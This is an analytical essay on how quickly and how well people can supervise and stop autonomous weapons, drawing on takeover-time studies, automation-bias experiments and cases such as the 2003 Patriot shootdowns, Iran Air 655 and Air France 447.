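Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw or security hole in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore wants armed forces to consider the damage all weapons of a type could do if they failed together, even when each is less likely to fail than a human-controlled weapon. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) argue more generally in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that wider deployment raises the upper limit of the harm.

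Scharre argues that people fail differently from autonomous weapons. A soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This seems right for soldiers who judge independently, but less convincing for supervisors who all look at the same software's output. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an army investigation criticised a culture of trusting the system without question. A whole corps of operators could share that culture and so make the same mistake.

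Multiplying by the number of weapons gives an upper limit on the damage, because weapons with the same flaw fail together only if they all meet the conditions that trigger it. Ten launchers that mistake a certain type of truck for a tank will all fail only if such trucks drive past all ten. Scharre thinks the conditions behind one of the two Patriot shootings could well have recurred, but those behind the other were probably too rare. An enemy who discovers a flaw can make all the weapons fail at once by creating the triggering conditions everywhere at the same time.

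### Delays vary

So far each delay has been a single number, but the same operator may need 4 seconds one day and 20 the next. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Time delay analysis* (2012), an American launch regulation, accounts for this variation by calling for a distribution of delays that includes the safety official's decision and reaction time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 8 seconds and a sigma of 0.5. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the times form the familiar bell curve. No time is below zero, most are fairly close to the median, and a few are very long. Sigma sets the spread, and at 0.5 about two-thirds of the responses take between 5 and 13 seconds. The share that arrives within t seconds is

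Φ(ln(t / 8) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ln the natural logarithm. For 5 seconds this gives about 17%, and for 20 seconds about 97%. So the same operator with the same equipment would nearly always fail to stop one attack and nearly always manage to stop another, depending on when the problem appeared. To say that this person "can intervene" means little unless one also says how much time there is.

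The time available also varies. The NRC treats both the time required and the time available as distributions and calculates the probability that the first exceeds the second. If the time available in the invented case is always 20 seconds, the operator is too late about 3% of the time. If it is also lognormal, with a median of 20 seconds and the same sigma, and the two times are independent, the operator is too late about 10% of the time. The typical margin is the same, but a slow response now sometimes coincides with a short deadline. In reality, the two times may not be independent. A confusing situation can easily slow the operator and shorten the deadline at once, which would raise the probability above 10%.

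### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. Two exist: the HARM, an American missile that an aircraft fires at a known or likely radar, and the Harpy. The other two were hypothetical drones that launch missiles and return to base, only one of which needs a person to approve each target. Scharre supposes that all four use the same seeker and software, and that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Any difference in the damage then comes from how people use the weapon.

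| Weapon | Who chooses the target? | How long can it search? | Wrong attacks before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A person, before launch | About 4½ minutes of flight | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2½ hours | One for each Harpy in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A person approves each target | Hours | One for each approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

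A HARM anti-radiation missile can hit the wrong target only if that target is in front of its seeker during its short flight, and the crew can then decline to fire another. The semi-autonomous drone can search a wider area, but after finding each target it must wait for a person to decide whether to attack. Scharre compares that person to a circuit breaker in a stock exchange, which halts trading before one fall in prices sets off the next. The fully autonomous drone has no such safeguard and can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles.

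The formula gives the HARM and the Harpy the same damage potential, one attack per weapon. Scharre nevertheless considers the Harpy more dangerous because it can search for more than 30 times as long and over a wider area, which makes it more likely to find a wrong target. A commander who used only the formula would miss this, and would also miss the difference in what the person knows at launch. Someone firing a HARM can check whether the target radar is in a town, while someone launching a Harpy can only judge whether it is acceptable to attack radars in the area in general.

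Scharre also sees a danger in drones that can return from a mission. A Harpy never returns, so nobody sends one on patrol, and launching one amounts to a decision to use force. A government might well send a reusable drone to patrol a border during a crisis, and if the drone were fully autonomous, it could start a war.

The comparison is weakest on the semi-autonomous drone, whose damage potential is low only if the operator can recognise a mistake. Scharre suggests that the drone could send an image of the target and its surroundings. An operator who sees only the software's label, "enemy radar", or never learns what the last missile hit, will approve the same mistake again. The drone will then fire all its missiles almost as surely as the autonomous one would, though more slowly.

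### When the first error is also the last

Most attack drones in today's wars are single-use weapons, and the formula is of little use for a single one of them. Each drone can attack only once, so a correcting order can prevent a wrong attack only if it arrives before impact.

Scharre quotes an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, an American F-15E launched an AGM-130 guided weapon at the supposed position of a Serbian radar. An officer in the aircraft steered the weapon using the picture from its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape later showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

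The crew had about nine seconds to see the steeple, understand it and decide, which left three for the weapon to turn. The officer needed nobody's permission. The mistaken coordinates had come from an operations centre before the launch, so a correction was needed throughout the flight, but the crew could not have known this until the last 12 seconds. A sharper camera would have helped them more than quicker reflexes. Under the invented distribution above, an operator with 12 seconds in all would succeed about 79% of the time.

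For a group of single-use weapons, the expected number of wrong hits is the number of weapons multiplied by the probability that the correction comes too late. If ten drones dive together with 5 seconds left, the invented distribution gives an average of about eight wrong hits. But if one order covers all ten, there is an 83% probability that they all hit and a 17% probability that none do.

The delay returns when crews launch weapons one after another. Suppose a battery launches a Harpy every ten minutes. Each can circle for two and a half hours, so up to 15 could be in the air before the first comes down. If the crew then discovers that the software is faulty, it can stop launching but cannot recall those already in the air.

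### Quick but wrong

A timely intervention can do harm, but the model so far treats every one as good. Scharre writes that the pilots of Air France flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but then misunderstood the aircraft's behaviour and stalled it, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

The NRC deals with this by calculating two probabilities. Pt is the probability that the operators act too late. Pc is the probability that they get it wrong even though they had enough time. The probability of failure is then

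P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Time pressure counts towards Pc because people in a hurry make more mistakes, so a faster response can be a worse one. Suppose an operator who works calmly is too late in 20% of cases and wrong in 5% of the rest, and so fails in 24% of all cases. If the armed force trains the same operator to react at once, so that only 5% of responses come too late but 25% of the rest are wrong, failures rise to about 29%. These numbers are invented too, and different numbers could favour speed. They show only that an armed force can't judge an intervention system by its reaction time alone.

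The NRC's formula covers people who fail to do something necessary. An operator can also stop a weapon that was working properly, and the harm this does depends on the weapon. Users who call off a Harop circling over a road lose some time, or at worst the munition, but a crew that tells a Phalanx to hold fire as a real missile approaches can lose the ship. In a simple example with invented numbers, a supervisor must decide whether to shoot down an object that is either an airliner with 200 people aboard or a missile that would kill 40 sailors. Counting lives alone, holding fire is better only if the chance that it is an airliner exceeds one in six. The law doesn't count this way, but the example shows why a supervisor with a vague suspicion can reasonably hesitate to stop the weapon. Unnecessary stops do the least harm with weapons that attack fixed targets, which are also the weapons that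 operators usually have the most time to stop.

Launch companies face the same difficulty when they lose contact with a rocket. It may be flying normally with a broken transmitter, in which case destroying it would drop debris needlessly, or it may be heading for a city. The FAA requires that an abort not put the public at more risk than letting the flight continue. Companies therefore decide before launch how long the rocket may fly without data, and a timer starts when the data stop. The flight ends when the timer reaches zero unless the data have returned. If a rocket flying normally would be over a populated area at that moment, the FAA advises waiting until it would have passed.

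A loitering munition that loses its link could follow a similar rule, but its users would have to know what lay beneath it when the timer ran out. The officer who diverted the weapon from the Serbian church had to decide quickly, and he also needed an empty field to send it to.

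## How fast and how well people take back control

The officer who turned the weapon away from the church had been steering it throughout its flight. People who only supervise an automated system, by contrast, lose track of what it is doing, so they respond late or wrongly when it fails. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Experiments on drivers, pilots and missile operators give some idea of how long they need to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do.

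### Losing track of the situation

In 1988 the American engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness. A presentation by SA Technologies, a company Endsley founded, lists its three levels as perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Suppose a supervisor is watching a loitering munition near a road. At the first level, the supervisor sees three vehicles on the screen. At the second, they realise the vehicles are ambulances leaving a battle. At the third, they expect the ambulances to enter the munition's search area in 40 seconds. A supervisor who reaches only the second level knows there is a problem but not how much time is left to solve it.

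Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects situation awareness. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions from stored rules. Some people decided everything themselves, some received recommendations, and some only watched the system decide. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness.

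Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively following someone else's solution. People who only watched noticed the basic facts about as well as those who did the task by hand, but understood less of what the facts meant. A weapon's supervisor could similarly know the position and speed of every object on the screen without realising that one of them is an airliner.

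How well people take back control also depends on which part of the work the machine does. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people do a simulated control task in which the computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. An armed force that tests a weapon only when it is working properly would therefore see the benefit of automating these actions but not the worse recovery after a failure.

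Both experiments used small laboratory tasks, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how long the delay would be in a command post. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the US Army, describe the same change of role in air defence. Crews that once operated their equipment against one threat at a time now manage a stock of missiles while computers handle much of each engagement. Hawley and colleagues sort the resulting problems into loss of situation awareness and decay of skills. They add that in air defence, as in many similar jobs, nobody understands well what the supervisor's role involves or how to train people for it.

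### How quickly drivers respond

Most of the data on taking back control come from cars. With level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. With level 3, the driver can read or watch a film until the car signals the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from this signal, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

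*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

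Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. Average takeover times had a mean of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls, so a long takeover time doesn't mean the driver couldn't have acted sooner. Other differences are harder to explain by choice. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds to the takeover time. A sound or vibration shortened it by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual warning, though few experiments tested this. Drivers also took over about one second faster the second time than the first.

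Average times are a poor guide to how much warning people need, because accidents happen to the slowest drivers. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, about 8% of them would have needed more than 7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that the published averages leave out drivers who never reacted at all, and they warn against using their results to set a generally safe warning time.

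Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and lists experiments with recommended warning times from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers in those experiments made their first deliberate input after about 2.7 seconds on average, and most of the recommended time, another 6 seconds, came after that. Liang and colleagues argue against one fixed warning time for all drivers. They also note that a warning can come too early, because drivers who see no danger may take it for a false alarm.

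Liang and colleagues' review also covers 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. These averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated drives. The review treats this as a difference between simulators and real cars. But manufacturers usually test such cars with trained drivers who expect the automation to fail, which could explain much of the gap.

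### From the first movement to a sound decision

A driver can brake before understanding what is on the road. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured this understanding separately. They showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars, seen from the driver's seat. After each video, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own.

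The longer people watched, the better they placed the cars, until the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In Endsley's terms, people perceived the layout fairly quickly but took much longer to get the information they would need to project how it would change. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) likewise estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

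| What the driver has done | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Looked away from the other task | 0.5 seconds |
| Put their hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds |
| Braked, steered or pressed a button | 2.7 seconds |
| Checked the mirrors | 3 seconds |
| Learned where the surrounding cars are | 7 to 12 seconds |
| Learned how fast those cars are moving | 20 seconds or more |
| Fully steadied the car | Up to 20 or 40 seconds |

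These times come from different experiments, so they do not describe a single takeover. The motorway test also demanded more than some emergencies do. A driver can safely brake for a stationary lorry without being able to draw a map of the traffic, but needs nearly that much knowledge of the traffic to swerve into the next lane.

Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went together with harder braking, sharper steering and more weaving within the lane. Haste may not have caused the rough driving, because an obstacle close ahead makes people react quickly and also forces them to brake hard.

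*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a Dutch simulator. The drivers got a warning 7 seconds before they would have hit a crash ahead and had to steer around it. Those with better situation awareness reacted sooner, especially in their reflexive movements. The quality of the manoeuvre seemed to depend more on spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation. If this also holds for weapons, a louder alarm would make the supervisor respond faster, but removing their other tasks would improve the decision more.

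The newest data come from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which covers 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 automation. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. For each, they calculated the time to collision, meaning how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed its speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

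The danger was often still growing after the human had taken control, so takeover time leaves out part of the response delay. Some of this growth is due to physics, since a car keeps getting closer to what is ahead until the brakes have slowed it enough, whoever is driving.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 took over faster than most drivers in these experiments. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. Within about two seconds, one of the two co-pilots in the cockpit announced that he had the controls, and he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A pilot has to push the nose down to recover from a stall, but the co-pilot held it up for most of the fall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic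 a little over four minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

The speed readings had come back within about a minute, so the crew had more than three minutes with working instruments. French investigators concluded that the pilots never recognised the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the nose was still high and the aircraft still stalled, because the warning needs valid speed readings and the computer rejects those below a certain value. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but when the co-pilot briefly did so, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

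The captain returned from resting about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off. He had far more experience than the co-pilot at the controls, but he had missed the beginning and had to work out the situation from instruments that seemed to contradict one another. An officer would be in much the same position when a weapon's operator called for permission.

The nuclear regulator's model separates acting too late from acting wrongly, and this crew mainly acted wrongly. Another minute at the same altitude would have helped only if they had used it to reconsider what the aircraft was doing. Other Airbus crews lost their speed readings at cruising altitude in those years and kept control, so the automation didn't make the accident inevitable. The investigators also faulted the pilots' training, which had not covered flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

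### Accepting the machine's answer

The Air France crew had no computer telling them what to do. When a machine does recommend a decision, people tend to accept it and to ignore contrary information or not look for it, a tendency called automation bias. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on decision aids that this bias can get worse under time pressure, when people are least able to check the recommendation.

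The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect, and all the instruments remained visible. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it.

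A person supervising an autonomous weapon may trust the system to flag doubtful targets and not look for any it missed. With semi-autonomous weapons, the more likely error is that the operator approves a wrong recommendation. Requiring approval for each attack therefore ensures that the weapon can't attack until a person approves, but it doesn't remove automation bias.

Later experiments tested decisions closer to targeting. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, asked people to decide whether simulated targets were enemies to be struck. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. Most participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, so professionals might well resist more. But the task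 was also short, and operators who have received good advice from a machine for a long time might trust it more than the participants did.

Experience with AI seems to affect people's reliance on it unevenly. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short course that teaches operators only what a targeting aid can do might therefore make them worse at overseeing it.

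Better displays don't easily solve the problem. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an early trial in which military personnel tried two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave detailed data but little help, and users found it created too much work. The other summarised the data graphically and searched for solutions itself, but users felt it left out details they needed to understand the problem fully. An operator who can't see why the software prefers a match has little basis for checking it.

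### Long watches and many machines

People also get worse at watching the longer they do it. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had air force cadets watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of warnings that combine smell and sound, notes that long periods of automated driving can likewise make drivers sleepy and less ready to respond. Its participants therefore sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving as part of the test.

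Cummings's laboratory later had volunteers supervise several simulated drones for four hours with very little to do. Many were distracted for much of the time, although some of these still performed well. Military work often alternates between quiet periods and short bursts of urgent work. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan expect operators to do worst in the bursts, because they have to reorient themselves just as information arrives fastest.

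Adding more weapons keeps an operator busy, but performance falls when there are too many. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested people who supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles that they could redirect in flight, with 13 or 14 people in each condition. New targets appeared every four minutes at the slow tempo and every two at the fast one. At both tempos, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and colleagues report a similar limit of about 16 in studies of air traffic control. The operators gave only high-level instructions and never steered anything by hand.

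Sixteen is not a general limit, because the number depends on how much attention each machine needs. Researchers who study the control of multiple robots estimate it as

number of machines = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it, and waiting time is how long the machine waits for the operator's attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. One operator could manage seven drones. If the operator also needs 10 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the number falls to four.

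The formula applies only when the drones need the operator's attention at different times. If a shared fault makes all four fail together, the operator reaches the fourth only after a minute. An armed force that staffs for what one person can handle on a normal day will have too few people when several weapons go wrong at once.

### From cars to weapons

The order of events in the driving experiments probably applies to weapons better than the times do. People are likely to react before they understand the situation, and to know where things are before they know where they are heading. The times may be shorter or longer because supervising a weapon differs from driving.

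Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road, the supervisor of a remote weapon sees only the output of its sensors and software. Looking longer at a wrong label doesn't help, so the supervisor needs a second source, such as raw video, another aircraft or a soldier near the target. Contacting one can take much longer than 20 seconds. Drivers in the takeover experiments also usually got a warning. On ordinary roads, many drivers noticed trouble without one. In 65.6% of the takeovers in which Wang and Zhou recorded braking or steering, the driver had begun to intervene before the automation switched off. But those drivers could see the car ahead, and someone supervising a weapon may get no comparable cue until it has hit the wrong object.

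In some ways the supervisor has an easier job than a driver. Drivers have to keep a moving car under control after they take over, while an operator who presses a hold-fire button has nothing more to do physically. But when stopping could let a missile through, the longer times needed to regain situation awareness matter. Estimates of how long a Patriot crew has to veto a shot range from a few seconds to the roughly 15 that Cummings and colleagues give. An attentive crew may need only part of that, but if the motorway figures are any guide, someone who has lost track would spend most of it learning what is where.

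Training can shorten the delay. Drivers in experiments took back control about a second faster after doing it just once, and an armed force can rehearse failures hundreds of times. It can also choose alert people and limit their shifts, which carmakers can't do with their customers. But the Air France pilots were trained professionals, and their training had left out the situation they met. Practice helps most with failures that instructors have thought of, and skills fade when crews stop using them. A trained supervisor may also have seen the system work correctly so often that they mistake a real warning for an error.

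Chains of authority can lengthen the delay, because a weapon's operator may have to ask a superior before intervening, whereas a driver can brake without permission. If each needs 12 seconds to understand what is happening, one after the other, they need 24 seconds before any time spent talking or deciding. A superior who has been watching the same screen from the start could answer much sooner, but would also have seen the same wrong label if the system had misidentified the target.

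## Emergencies in which the weapon fails or picks the wrong target

A supervisor can correct a weapon only if there is some sign that it is going wrong. Malfunctions are often visible. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at a South African army exercise went out of control and fired, killing nine soldiers. People nearby could see that something was wrong but had no time to stop the gun. Other failures give no sign. For example, a transmitter can stop sending while the cockpit display still looks normal.

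Misidentification is harder to notice, because a hit on the wrong target looks like a success in the control cabin until information from outside the system shows otherwise.

An enemy can also fake that outside information. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at these decoys. A Russian officer who checked the target on a drone's video would also have seen a launcher.

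Escalation between opposing systems may be the hardest emergency to recognise, because each weapon can work as designed while each side sees only an attack on itself. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes a small example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which both sides were American. A Patriot air-defence battery locked its radar on to an F-16, and the pilot was alerted to the radar and attacked the battery. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site.

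### The British Tornado

Patriot is a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks and shows it to the operators as a symbol. A person has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait. The battery fired, killing both airmen.

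The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew. The descending Tornado met its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq.

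The crew challenged the Tornado using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer an electronic signal with a code, but got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display, so the airmen didn't know they weren't answering. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. Headquarters might have told the crew what was flying nearby, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

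Published accounts give the Patriot crew anywhere from under ten seconds to about a minute to decide. The one-minute figure comes from the RAF inquiry and is the best available, because the inquiry had witness statements from both British and American personnel. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew followed the rules and was not negligent, but it does not say how long the crew had. Some of the shorter figures may refer to the time available to veto an automatic launch, which Bode and Watts put at only a few seconds for Patriot operators. They also write that the army used automatic mode in this war, but in the British account the crew decided to launch, so a person seems to have approved this shot.

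The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit its own position, and the army had trained it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before a Patriot fired. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how they arranged this in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

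On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also detected an apparent missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The agreement made all of them "increasingly confident", but it was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same software can easily make the same error.

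According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the command centre then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready removed the last obstacle to firing. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

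The second look had turned a preparatory step into the decision to fire, and the officer who took that step either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

The accounts conflict on the order. According to the *Post*, the command centre ordered the launch outright. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated launch procedures, but gives no details. Hawley's team read the army's investigation documents and interviewed people who knew the system, and his version explains how an order to prepare could lead to a launch. His version is more convincing, but parts of the investigation reports are classified.

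*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources, reports that the crew could also have pressed a tab on the display to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a missile on another battery's screen. Officers there had orders to launch too, but they had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to shoot, but its commanders did nothing because they no longer trusted the system.

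Nobody can check these details against recordings, because the battalion's data recorders were not working. If the details are right, crews with the same equipment caught the same kind of error when they had more time or had just learned to distrust the display. An earlier warning might also have helped. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but an internal army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

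### Two engagements out of eleven

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley's team investigated. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so the units hit the wrong target in 18% of engagements.

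Eleven engagements are too few to establish a long-run rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The figure also doesn't measure how often Patriot misidentified the friendly aircraft it encountered. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the war, compared with nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage. If each sortie counts as one chance to make a mistake, the two shootdowns amount to one mistake in 20,500 chances.

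Real targets were so rare that even that low error rate made nearly one engagement in five wrong. With the same traffic, cutting the share of wrong engagements to 1% would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. This calculation is rough, because many of the aircraft never came near a Patriot. But it shows why largely automatic operation, which the Defense Science Board thought necessary against heavy missile attacks, could be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

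Hawley traces the shootings to problems with crew training and experience that began long before them. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but the crews' training never covered this. The army considered Patriot a great success in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards reduced the crews' training and experience. Instructors emphasised rote drills, and inexperienced people held key positions. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The operators have the authority to stop it but cannot tell when they should, so a supervised weapon becomes fully autonomous without any change to its hardware.

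The evidence for this is a detailed case study with no comparison group of better-trained crews. The explanation also has to account for the times when crews held fire. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is accurate, Patriot crews ignored nearly all of them, so they did not always obey the machine. Poor training probably mattered most when the display was convincing and time was short. Hawley doubts that training can solve the problem, because people are bad at staying vigilant for long periods. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

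After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, and Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The army later replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement, according to *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

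### When people make the decision

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the navy's system for tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles, but the captain made the decision to fire.

According to Bode and Watts, the airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 and the captain decided four minutes later. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The attack on the *Stark* a year earlier had led the United States to give its captains more freedom to shoot first. Sailors took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. A change of track number may partly explain this. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new number, and the old one went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier,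 so anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft losing height.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft. That probably overstates what Aegis did. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), as quoted by Bode and Watts, found that Aegis had "performed as designed" but could not determine aircraft types, which required human judgement. Aegis had the altitude right, but the crew had to work out the type of aircraft.

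The frigate USS *Sides* received the same radar data through a link, but its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The frigate's specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. The *Vincennes* had sent several radio warnings, and its crew took the silence as a sign of hostility, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to those channels. As with the Tornado, a missing reply was treated as evidence of an enemy, although a friendly or civilian aircraft could equally have failed to reply.

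On 8 January 2020, an Iranian short-range Tor-M1 unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 with two missiles just after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Iranian commanders said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

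Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021, a month after Bode and Watts's study. They blamed the crew's failure to realign the missile unit after moving it. This made its display wrong by 107 degrees, so the airliner seemed to approach from a different direction. They also found that the operator had broken the rules by firing without permission. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, called the account incomplete. The operator fired the two missiles about half a minute apart, which left some time to reconsider before the second.

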